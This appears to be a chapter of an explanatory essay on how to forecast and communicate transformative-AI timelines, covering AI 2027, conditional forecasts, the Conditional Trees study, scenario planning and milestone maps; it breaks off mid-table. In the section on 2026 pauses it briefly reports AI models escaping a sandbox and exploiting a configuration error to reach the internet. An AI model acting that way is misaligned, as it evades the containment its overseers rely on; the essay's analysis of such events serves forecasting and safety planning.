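In response to the complaint about the mode, one *AI 2027* author suggested that a forecaster may build a scenario around her most likely year if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of her distribution and she is open about what the year represents. This is a sensible test, and some forecasts fail it. Forecaster A gives only a 12% chance of arrival by her most likely year, so a scenario set in that year would mislead people even if it were clearly labelled. *AI 2027* did less well on openness than on the percentile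 condition, because it put the year in the title and explained what the year meant in a footnote.

### What a definite forecast needs

Kokotajlo and colleagues had good reasons to be specific. They complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they wanted people to be able to work out years later who had been right. In the PDF edition, they predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and that by early 2026 AI would be making the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. A critic can check these claims one at a time and identify where the story first goes wrong.

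Readers need a date for each step to check a scenario's predictions, but they don't need one year to represent all the steps. They could have checked the same predictions if AI 2027 had been named after OpenBrain, the fictional AI company in the scenario.

Lifland told AXRP that a reader called Peter Johnson, and later titotal, had found real problems in the timelines model. These were the most useful corrections, and they were possible because the group had published its assumptions and calculations, which gave readers far more to check than the year in the title. The story itself produced less debate than the group wanted. They had planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped.

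A date also makes a forecast easier to score, but only if it comes with a probability. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected this prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. But Anthropic hadn't made clear how likely it thought the event was, although phrases such as "we expect" sounded like more than 50%. If Anthropic meant 60% and the event doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.36. If it meant 20%, its score is 0.04, which is very good, so people who know only the date can't tell whether the forecast was bad or a reasonable warning.

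Another defence is that an early date can be a responsible warning even when the forecaster thinks it will probably be wrong. A second commenter on Ord's essay replied to the first that a leading forecaster might have a duty to tell people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. The argument is sound, since people buy fire insurance for much smaller chances. But such a warning has to include the probability of early arrival, such as a one-in-five chance within three years. If a forecaster issues many warnings like that, about four in five will look like false alarms. She can defend them afterwards if she stated the chance at the time, but not if she gave only a year.

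The argument for a single year is strongest when the aim is to get attention. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. Twelve days after the launch, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast episode from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security. Lifland estimates that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

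It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the year. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. He describes himself as a part-time volunteer in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but Lifland thinks he was probably a very large contributor to the scenario's success. The New York Times columnist also mentioned *Situational Awareness*, a report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that many people in policy circles had read. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but he reached his audience without putting the year in the title. An invitation to a policy podcast also doesn't show that any official made a different decision.

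A year in the title may still have helped, because it is short, slightly alarming and easy to repeat, but the same qualities make it easy to leave out the footnote.

### How to report the uncertainty instead

To avoid this problem, a forecaster has to give the public a summary almost as brief as naming a year. The table shows four ways to report Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026. The last uses a sentence Ord suggested for forecasters in general.

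| Format | The forecast |
|---|---|
| 80% range | 2027 to some time after 2050 |
| Five percentiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%) | 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036, after 2050 |
| Chance per US presidential term | 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later |
| Words | Forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040 |

The range reflects how little anyone knows, but readers can easily mistake its ends for limits, even though there is a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside it. It also doesn't show that the early years are much more likely than the late ones. Adding the median partly fixes this, because readers can see that 2030 is close to the early end. The 25% and 75% points (calculated here from the presidential terms) show that half of the probability lies between 2028 and 2036, which readers would probably not guess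 from the range alone.

Percentiles are hard to use in conversation, even for the person who chose them. When the interviewer asked Lifland for his 25th and 75th percentiles, he had to reconstruct them from memory. For AI that automates coding, he gave a 20th percentile of about the end of 2027 and a 75th in the late 2030s or perhaps 2040, and referred listeners to the website for the rest. A year is much easier to remember, so it is usually the part of a forecast that people repeat.

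Forecasting by presidential term avoids this problem because there is no year to repeat. Officials are also likely to ask how probable it is that AGI will arrive while they are in office, and this format answers that question. It suits Americans best, and its numbers go out of date as a term runs down. A careless headline writer could still announce that AGI is coming in the next term, although Kokotajlo gave that only a 35% chance.

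Ord offered his sentence in reply to the commenter who worried about the public, and said he didn't yet know the best way to communicate the uncertainty. He thinks many audiences appreciate experts who admit they are unsure. His wording is clear and gives critics no precise date to attack, but it is too vague to score. Based on the figures in Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's probability of arrival before 2030 was a little over one in three, and Ord's was roughly one in seven. "Can't rule out" covers both, and would also cover one in a hundred. "Probably" before 2040 barely fits Ord, whose median was 2038. It doesn't fit the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert expected AGI in 2050, so whether the sentence is accurate also depends on who counts as a leading forecaster.

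A reader of the AI Futures Project's January post recommended using words like "likely" and "almost certain" more consistently, as intelligence analysts do by tying each one to a fixed range of probability. This works well among people who know the scale, but a newspaper reader probably doesn't, so it is safer to print the number next to the word.

Adding up the terms gives a better sentence for the public: Kokotajlo thinks there is a bit more than a one-in-four chance of AGI by January 2029, and almost a two-in-three chance by January 2033. This is about as short as Ord's sentence, anyone can score it later, and it would be quite hard for a journalist to reduce it to one date. It still needs a brief explanation of what Kokotajlo means by AGI, and it may also need a condition. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, are conditional on AI development going as fast as is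 technically feasible, and a headline that left this out would present a forecast about one possible policy as an unconditional forecast.

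## What do conditional forecasts and scenarios add?

People's choices will partly determine when transformative AI arrives. Companies choose how much to spend on training and whether to carry on after an accident, and governments can subsidise the work or forbid it. A forecaster who gives a date without conditions therefore has to predict politics and investment as well as technology, and her readers can't tell which of these affected her date.

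Some of these choices became visible in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the pause had begun 11 days earlier. Anthropic also paused some of its training, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would provide an extra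 year or two.

Eleven days make no visible difference to a forecast measured in years. The pauses matter more as evidence of what people may do next, and an invented example shows how that evidence enters a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a serious slowdown, in which governments or companies hold back the largest training runs for at least a year. She thinks transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2032 if the slowdown happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

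0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 50% = 41%

Then a model escapes and its developer stops training. She now thinks a slowdown is much more likely, at 47%. But an AI that can break out of its sandbox is also more capable than she had assumed, so she raises her other two figures to 20% and 60%. Her overall probability is still 41%, so a reader who follows only that number would miss that she has changed her mind about both the technology and the politics.

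The 41% is also of little use to a minister deciding whether to seek a slowdown, because his decision would change that figure. He needs a forecast for each choice.

### Forecasts at full speed

The AI Futures Project did not settle until August 2026 on making its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and it admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about these, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. A date forecast in August may therefore rest on different assumptions from one forecast earlier in the year.

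The group thinks a full-speed forecast is more informative than one that tries to guess how likely each degree of slowdown is. To estimate how long regulation would delay AI, the group also needs to forecast when AI would arrive without the regulation. On 5 August, eleven days before the forecasts appeared, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulation to pace frontier AI development in the United States.

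The simplest of its August models shows how much a forecast can depend on its condition. The model follows the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the factor stood at 2, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that AI would have taken over coding when the factor reached 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. If a slowdown that began at once halved the pace, the date would be early 2030. A newspaper that printed "2028" without the condition would be reporting the forecast under one policy, while the group that made the forecast is arguing for a different policy.

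The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is also imprecise. It rules out a government ban, but it leaves unclear whether the forecast should allow for a recession that cuts investment in data centres, which isn't a technical obstacle either. Brendan Halstead noted in the same update that the model's inputs dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more investment.

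### The missing fifth of the 2050 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's widely quoted median of 2050 for AGI depends on a different kind of condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The Institute first asked its experts how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year of arrival under that assumption. To get the overall probability for any year, a reader has to multiply the conditional probability for that year by 80%.

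| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Interpolating linearly between those dates puts it around 2057, so dropping the condition makes the panel's forecast about seven years too early. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a quoted median year of 2047, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by that year.

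These products are only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, one member is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, given that, 90% sure that it will come by 2050. Another gives 80% and 20%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own overall probabilities for 2050 are 90%, 16% and 25%, so the median is 25%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if the members who are surer that AGI will arrive also expect it sooner, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. Real panels probably tend towards this pattern, which makes the product a reasonable estimate for them.

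The Institute's question sets no condition about policy, so its experts presumably allowed for slowdowns, whereas the AI Futures Project excludes them. This difference explains some of the gap of more than twenty years between the two groups' dates, but probably not much, since a slowdown of a year or two would be short by comparison.

### What an answer is worth

Conditional forecasts can also show which uncertainties are worth resolving. In the invented example, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.242 (lower is better) if she has to stay at 41%. Suppose she could learn in advance whether the slowdown will happen. She would then say either 15% or 50%, and her expected score would be

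0.25 × (0.15 × 0.85) + 0.75 × (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.219

which is about 9% lower. That is a modest gain for an event that divides her forecast so sharply. Most of her uncertainty would remain, because in the likelier case, with no slowdown, arrival by 2032 is a coin toss.

Learning whether a more dramatic event will happen can improve a forecast much less. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a laboratory announces a breakthrough that would raise a forecaster's probability to 90%. Learning whether this will happen cuts her expected score by only about 1%, since she will almost certainly learn that it won't. A question is useful when it has a fair chance of producing an answer that would change the forecast.

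McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute built a method on this principle. In *Conditional Trees*, they looked for events in the near future that would most change people's estimate of a distant outcome. The outcome they chose was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The same method would work with the arrival of transformative AI as the outcome.

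Researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best of these events, made it more concrete, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewee then moved on to a later date and looked for a stronger sign of danger. This produced a simple tree with a probability of extinction at each step.

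A team of writers turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answers. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question so the team could shorten the list, then about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

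For every question, the superforecasters gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues used these to calculate how much each forecaster expected the answer to improve her logarithmic score, then divided this by the improvement she would expect from learning the outcome itself. The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. The division matters because these superforecasters put extinction at only 0.25% on average, so they could expect only a small absolute improvement from any answer. By this measure, the answer to the slowdown question in the invented example would remove about 8% of the uncertainty.

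| Question | Uncertainty removed (superforecasters' average) |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI shuts people out of voting, money or movement | 3.55% |
| OpenAI solves the alignment of superintelligence (the best of the platform questions) | 0.28% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 0.14% |

The last two rows come from a comparison set of ten popular questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full did better than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

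The comparison somewhat favors the new method, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because the platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The numbers are also fragile because only seven or eight people rated each question, so one strong opinion could lift an average. Every question had at least one rater who expected to learn almost nothing from it. The quick first round was a poor filter for the experts. As a check, the team had included one randomly chosen low-ranked question, and the experts rated it second among the questions for 2030. Finally, the superforecasters were predicting how their own minds would change, and nobody will know whether they were right until the questions start to resolve in 2030 and someone asks the superforecasters again.

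The row on human-level intelligence is the most interesting for timelines. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from whether machines match people, but among experts worried about AI the same question scored 4.19%, their third-highest score. The two groups disagreed even more about whether anyone would have built an aligned AGI by 2070, a question that removed 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty and 0.4% of the superforecasters'. *Conditional Trees* can't show how much these gaps reflect knowledge and how much temperament, because all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

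*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the general technique of asking people many conditional questions about the same outcome to see which conditions matter to each person. A reader can also borrow another forecaster's list of conditions and fill in her own probabilities. Two people whose dates for transformative AI are ten years apart might find this way that they agree about the technology and disagree only about whether governments will step in, and they could then focus their debate on that question.

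### Why a condition is not an effect

The minister from the first example can't conclude from the 15% and 50% figures that a slowdown would cut the chance of arrival by 35 percentage points, because the futures in which a slowdown happens may differ from the others in ways besides the slowdown itself.

Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to turn out fast or slow, and that fast progress makes a slowdown more likely because it frightens people.

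| Progress | Chance of a slowdown | Arrival by 2032 without it | Arrival by 2032 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Slow | 10% | 20% | 10% |

A slowdown again has a 25% chance overall, but progress is fast in four-fifths of the futures that contain one. The chance of arrival by 2032 is therefore 34% given a slowdown and 44% without one, a gap of only 10 points. Imposing a slowdown, however, would lower the chance by 40 points if progress is fast and by 10 if it is slow, or 25 on average. A minister who mistook the gap for the policy's effect would underestimate that effect by more than half. If most slowdowns instead happened because investors lost faith in a disappointing technology, he would overestimate it.

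McCaslin and colleagues allowed non-causal links in their trees and did not ask the interviewees whether the links they had in mind were causal. That suits a search for warning signs, since an event can reveal danger without causing it, but not a choice between policies.

A forecaster can better estimate the effect by asking what would happen if a slowdown came for some reason unrelated to AI progress, or by giving separate answers for fast and slow progress, as in the table. In the Institute's plan for a full forecasting project, experts and skilled forecasters predict in a separate step which policies would reduce a risk most and what they would cost. The AI Futures Project instead uses its model, which since August has explicitly simulated the training run of the leading AI system. The group can therefore reduce the supply of computing power in the model and hold everything else fixed.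 This gives a direct estimate of the causal effect, but the estimate depends on the model correctly describing how computing power turns into progress.

### When the condition never comes true

A forecast of "50% by 2032 without a slowdown" can't be scored if a slowdown happens, which has a 25% chance in the example. If the condition were unlikely to be met, a forecaster could predict almost anything with little risk of being scored.

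The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption is already in doubt, because a company that stops training for 11 days isn't going that fast. A pause that short can't account for a two-year error, but a series of longer ones might, and the group has not said how much interruption would mean its forecasts no longer apply. If AI takes over coding in 2031, the forecasters and their critics could therefore each claim, with some justification, to have been right.

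A measurable threshold would help, such as no more than three months of interruption in total at the leading company. So would publishing the probability of the condition and the overall forecast alongside the conditional ones. The figures must then be consistent. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a 15% chance of transformative AI with a slowdown and 50% without one, her overall forecast has to be 41%. She can also be scored whatever happens, first on the probability she gave to the slowdown and then on whichever conditional forecast applies. With logarithmic scoring, the two penalties add up to the penalty for forecasting the combined result, so she gains nothing by making a weak forecast conditional on an unlikely event.

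Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects pairs of this kind from the public. Anyone can forecast whether each of the four most informative signs from the Institute's project will occur, and then the chance of extinction if it does and if it doesn't. One forecast in each pair will eventually apply, but the series doesn't close until July 2100, and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to see her score. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing the method on subjects where the important outcomes come sooner, and the Institute has tried it on baseball games.

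Even careful people find conditional forecasts difficult. The superforecasters' first answers often contradicted one another, implying that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction. It is easy to make the same mistake with timelines. A forecaster might say that transformative AI has a 41% chance of arriving by 2032, that there is a 75% chance of no slowdown, and that without a slowdown the chance of arrival is 60%. But the last two figures imply that the overall chance of arrival is at least 45%. The Institute checked for such contradictions in its survey and asked people to revise their answers. This kind of check makes answers consistent but can't make them accurate, and McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate.

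Each yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of possible futures, so four conditions produce 16 and ten produce 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues asked for a forecast in each of the 16 futures created by their four best questions, but they considered the task so laborious that they gave it only to the superforecasters. Each added condition also makes a forecast less likely to apply. If a date depends on there being no slowdown, no recession, no war over Taiwan, no shortage of electricity and no shortage of data, and each of these has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 33%.

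The best remedy is to keep only the few conditions that matter most, which the measure of informativeness is meant to identify. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend shorter trees and only one or two finished questions from each interview, because their process took more than 20 interviews and a lot of writing.

### Scenario planning

Planners used conditions long before anyone measured their value. In scenario planning, a group describes several different futures in words, usually without probabilities, so that decision-makers can see how a policy would fare in each. In the simplest version, the planners list the forces that could shape the future and pick two that matter greatly to the decision and whose direction nobody can predict. They then combine two possible outcomes for each force to get four scenarios. For AI, the two uncertainties might be whether AI automates its own research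 and whether rivalry between the United States and China escalates.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. It wanted to vary more than two factors, so it used morphological analysis, which combines many factors at once. The British government used the same method for a set of AI scenarios for 2030.

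The Centre started with 25 factors that could change important decisions, such as where billions in investment go or what an international agreement says. It then looked for factors that were as independent of one another as possible and sat in the middle of the chain of causes. It set aside public backlash as too far upstream, because a backlash would act mainly by making a halt to the scaling of AI or a safety treaty more likely. It set aside job losses as too far downstream, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Nine factors remained:

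- AI agents that are economically useful
- AI research that runs at least three times faster because of AI
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of alignment that still works when people can no longer check the AI's work
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- a single developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful models whose weights anyone can download
- an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments
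- a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China

The Centre treated each factor as either present or absent, which gives 512 combinations. Nobody could examine every combination, so it worked through pairs and triplets of factors and discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out a race between the two governments without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority until it was speeding up its own development. It also ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead unless there was an international agreement. The four exclusions it describes leave 210 combinations. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures and revised them over several months with outside experts.

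A government can't learn from a date, or even a full distribution of dates, whether the first transformative system will belong to one company with a long lead or to several in a close race, and the right preparations differ. The nine factors in the scenarios record whether something happens but not when, so a future with automated research could be two years away or ten. Forecasters can combine the two approaches by using each scenario as the condition for a forecast. They could give one distribution of arrival dates for futures with a treaty and another for futures with a race, and readers would see how much of the uncertainty about timing comes from politics.

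The way the Centre pruned its list deserves some scepticism. Its rule against races without automated research assumes that governments wait until a technology is proven, but states have raced to build weapons that nobody yet possessed. This rule would leave only three scenarios in the two-axis grid in the example above. The rule about front-runners also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, although the definitions allow it.

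The pauses of 2026 exposed another weakness, because a planner using only the Centre's nine factors would have had nowhere to record them. The closest event on the Centre's list was a leading company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy, which should in theory force it to stop. The Centre left this event out of the nine, partly because it was unclear whether a company would find a way to carry on. OpenAI did stop twice, but after escapes rather than because of a threshold in its policy.

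### Does detail mislead?

A common objection to scenarios is that every added detail makes a story less probable and more convincing. If a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. "The United States and China begin an AI race" may sound like speculation, but adding "after an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a power grid" makes it sound like an explanation, although the longer version can't be more likely.

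The Institute's interviews partly support the objection. Many experts said that building a tree made them think in new ways, but they also tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their own interviewing encouraged this. In their contradictory answers, the superforecasters made the same error of treating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. If people with excellent forecasting records make that mistake when working with bare numbers, readers of a well-written story probably will too.

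The objection applies fully to a single long narrative such as *AI 2027*. It is weaker against a set of typical futures, because each of the Centre's ten or so stories represents roughly twenty combinations, which together can be fairly likely even though the story itself is not. A plan also rarely depends on a whole story coming true. A procedure for containing an escaped model is useful in both a future with a treaty and a future with a race, so its usefulness depends on the chance of an escape, which is much higher than the chance of either story.

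Writing out a scenario in detail can also expose doubts that a list of probabilities would not, since a writer who has to explain how a treaty came about may discover that she doesn't find it plausible. The Centre's checks on pairs and triplets serve a similar purpose. The danger is that readers will think a scenario is probable because it is vivid, and a warning in a preface probably does little to prevent that.

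### Scoring a story without numbers

Critics also complain that nobody can score a scenario that has no probability. The Centre says its scenarios are not predictive, so it can deny having been wrong if the world of 2030 resembles none of them, while a forecaster who published a bad probability distribution could not.

Some planners leave probabilities out of their scenarios because officials who learn that one future has a 40% chance and another 5% may prepare only for the first, which defeats the purpose of using scenarios. But readers who get no probabilities tend to invent them. Someone who sees that six scenarios out of ten end badly may well conclude that the chance of a bad ending is 60%. That would be a serious mistake with the Centre's set, because the number of scenarios of each kind depends partly on what its authors thought policymakers should look at. For example, they left out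 futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, and said this was not because they considered such futures unlikely.

The Centre has also made more predictions than it admits. When it discards a combination as implausible, it gives that combination a very low probability, and events can contradict that judgement. If the US and Chinese governments each launch a project worth more than $10 billion to win an AI race before AI has tripled the speed of AI research, the Centre will have wrongly ruled out that combination. The exclusions are the easiest part of the set to test, so planners would do well to publish them as prominently as the scenarios.

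Several of the nine factors could become ordinary forecasting questions with little work. The Centre defines powerful open models as those trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and its safety agreement has a minimum number of members, so these two factors lack only a deadline and a probability. The planners could also give a probability to each group of scenarios and to "none of these", with the total adding up to 100%. The probability of "none of these" would be the most informative. A team that put it at 5% would be claiming that its ten scenarios cover nearly everything that could happen, which few readers who followed AI during 2026 would believe.

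## Can forecasts of milestones replace a final date?

A forecaster can also put dates on the steps that lead to transformative AI. Some of these milestones are only a year or two away, so people can forecast them with ordinary methods and soon learn whether they were right. If the forecaster also knows how the early steps lead to the later ones, she can work forwards from them instead of guessing the final date directly. Gruetzemacher proposed a method for this in 2019 as an alternative to date-only forecasts.

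### How to distil a map

He calls the method judgmental distillation mapping. The forecasters start with more material than anyone could use at once, including trends in data, existing expert forecasts, and descriptions of technologies that might come next. Some of the descriptions could come from a workshop that Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) designed in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* by adapting a planning technique called scenario network mapping. In a typical session of the original technique, participants think of several hundred possible developments and keep 30 to 50 of them.

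The forecasters then question experts in several rounds of interviews and questionnaires. They might show an expert an extrapolated trend and ask whether it looks reasonable. If she disagrees, she explains what she would expect instead, and the forecasters can put her objection to other experts. Gradually they reduce the material to a directed graph, a map of roughly 6 to 20 technologies (the nodes) with arrows between them. An arrow means that one technology helps bring about another, and its weight shows how strong the effect is.

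The last step is to add dates. Experts forecast the nearest technologies directly, giving a full probability distribution for each. They could use a prediction market, or the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. Gruetzemacher doesn't think these methods work for technologies further along the map, so he calculates those dates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random arrival date for each near technology from its distribution, follows the arrows to work out when the later technologies would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. If general intelligence arrives by 2040 in 30% of the runs, its probability of arriving by then is 30%.

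In 2019, Gruetzemacher published an example map with simulated dates for two next-generation technologies, one in language understanding and one in adaptive learning. The map shows how the calculation works, but he assigned the input distributions at random and warned that it was not a forecast.

### Two steps and a second route

To see what the simulation adds, suppose that transformative AI requires step A and then step B, and that each takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. The table gives the total time for each of the nine equally likely combinations.

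| | B takes 1 year | B takes 2 years | B takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 year | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| A takes 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| A takes 6 years | 7 | 8 | 12 |

Each step has a median of 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. But the total is 4 years or less in only four of the nine cases, and its median is 7 years.

Now suppose other researchers are trying an approach that needs neither step and is equally likely to take 3 or 9 years. AI arrives when the faster route succeeds. By year 3, the new approach has a 50% chance of success and the old one has a one-in-three chance, so the chance that at least one has succeeded is 67%. The median therefore falls to 3 years, even though each route takes 6 years on average.

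Overlooking a route therefore tends to make a forecast too late, while adding up medians tends to make it too early. A forecaster who made both mistakes here would say 4 years, which is close to the right answer only because the errors roughly cancel.

The result also depends on whether the steps are independent. If a shortage of computing power slows both A and B, they might both take 1 year, both take 2 or both take 6. The first route then takes 2, 4 or 12 years with equal probability, and the medians do add up. A recession or a war would delay most of the technologies on a real map at once, so a simulation that draws each date separately will make the forecast look too certain.

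A milestone is also evidence about what comes after it. With only the first route, the chance of transformative AI within 3 years starts at 33%. If A takes 1 year, the chance rises to 67%, and if A is still unfinished after 2 years, it falls to zero. With the second route also available, the chance starts at 67%, and learning about A can only move it to between 50% and 83%. Learning how long A takes improves the expected Brier score by a third with one route and by about 8% with two. A milestone is a much weaker signal when transformative AI can arrive by a path that avoids it, and nobody knows how many such paths exist.

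### What the method costs

Gruetzemacher described the method before showing that it worked. In his 2020 dissertation, also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he reports developing and demonstrating two new mapping techniques, alongside a survey, interviews, a Delphi study and an analysis of the research literature. Two of the techniques he demonstrated produced forecasts. He knew of no earlier study demonstrating a holistic forecasting framework in any field.

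A demonstration can show that people can carry out the steps, but not that the dates are accurate. In 2019 Gruetzemacher had suggested including some targets due within one to three years, so that forecasters could check the method gradually.

He acknowledges that the method needs many experts with different backgrounds, and forecasters skilled enough to divide up the material, write separate questions for each expert and merge the answers into one map. The merging relies heavily on the forecasters' judgement, and experts who all come from one organisation may share its biases. He thinks a full round might be realistic about once a year. He expects recruiting experts to be harder for universities than for companies, which can call on their own staff, or for rich funders, which can pay.

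Other specialists thought this kind of map would be valuable but hard to make. For a 2020 research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (not the later survey paper of the same name), Gruetzemacher and four colleagues asked experts to rate research questions from 1 to 5. The question of how to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI scored 4.2 for importance, above the average of 3.83, but 2.83 for feasibility, below the average of 3.35. Only nine people rated this question, so the exact scores mean little.

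In 2009 a workshop tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI, and its organisers were disappointed that it hadn't produced a straightforward one. In Gruetzemacher's view, AI had arguably completed at least half of the tasks on the map by 2019. But the remaining tasks could be much harder and the list could be incomplete, so AI was not necessarily halfway to human level. The participants seem to have been better at naming tasks AI would have to do than at working out how they fitted together.

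### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) aims to find AI capabilities whose arrival would warn of larger changes to come. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground because the birds reacted to bad air before people did.

They share the usual doubts about expert surveys, but their main complaint would apply even if the surveys were accurate. A list of expert dates doesn't explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds, and it gives a government nothing to watch for in the meantime. Projects that track AI progress, by contrast, measure many things but don't identify which matter most.

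The organisers of a canary study first choose the event they want warning of, such as human-level AI. Experts then list the milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the whole path to human-level AI, but she knows the limits of the methods she uses every day. A psychologist knows what people can do that machines still can't. The organisers can treat overcoming each of these limitations as a milestone.

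Next, the experts draw arrows from each milestone to the ones that depend on it. They can do this separately and merge their maps in a discussion, or work as a group and vote where they can't agree. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that later progress can't avoid.

To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews that Cremer had held with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The two of them drew the arrows themselves and stress that the map is far from definitive. They found three candidates:

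- abstract representations that keep the different features of a thing separate, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning both depend on;
- a flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise its old interpretations;
- the ability to reason about things that can't be seen in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

Organisers can also use the method to look for warnings of a particular harm. For election manipulation, they would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what holds them back. The campaigners might say that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language and machine learning would then work out which advances would make bots more convincing, and regulators could watch for those.

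Five years later, the trial map shows how hard it can be to use canaries, the milestones meant to give early warning of larger changes. AI systems now write grammatical prose and solve research-level mathematics problems. The map's arrows imply that AI had to learn the underlying representations before it could acquire those skills. Either the arrows were wrong, or AI passed that milestone at a time that is hard to identify because there is no agreed test for it. In both cases the canary was no use as a warning, because people can only infer what happened to it from the changes it was supposed to precede.

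Counting how many other milestones each one unlocks is also a rough way to choose among them. A milestone that unlocks ten others is a poor signal if everyone already knows it will arrive next year. The measure of informativeness that McCaslin and colleagues used avoids this problem because it accounts for how likely the event is. But it requires probabilities, and Cremer and Whittlestone worry that putting numbers on very broad questions would give a false sense of certainty.

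Cremer and Whittlestone also note that a canary is useful only if it appears some time before the larger change, and progress might sometimes be too fast for that. They add that the map could speed up AI progress by showing researchers which problems to work on. They would accept some false alarms, because they think wasting a little effort on the wrong milestone is better than missing an important one. They say the only way to learn how accurate the method is would be to use it and track its predictions.

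### Ladders in use

The milestone forecasts that people quote today are mostly ladders, with one rung above another and no side routes. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses these main rungs:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
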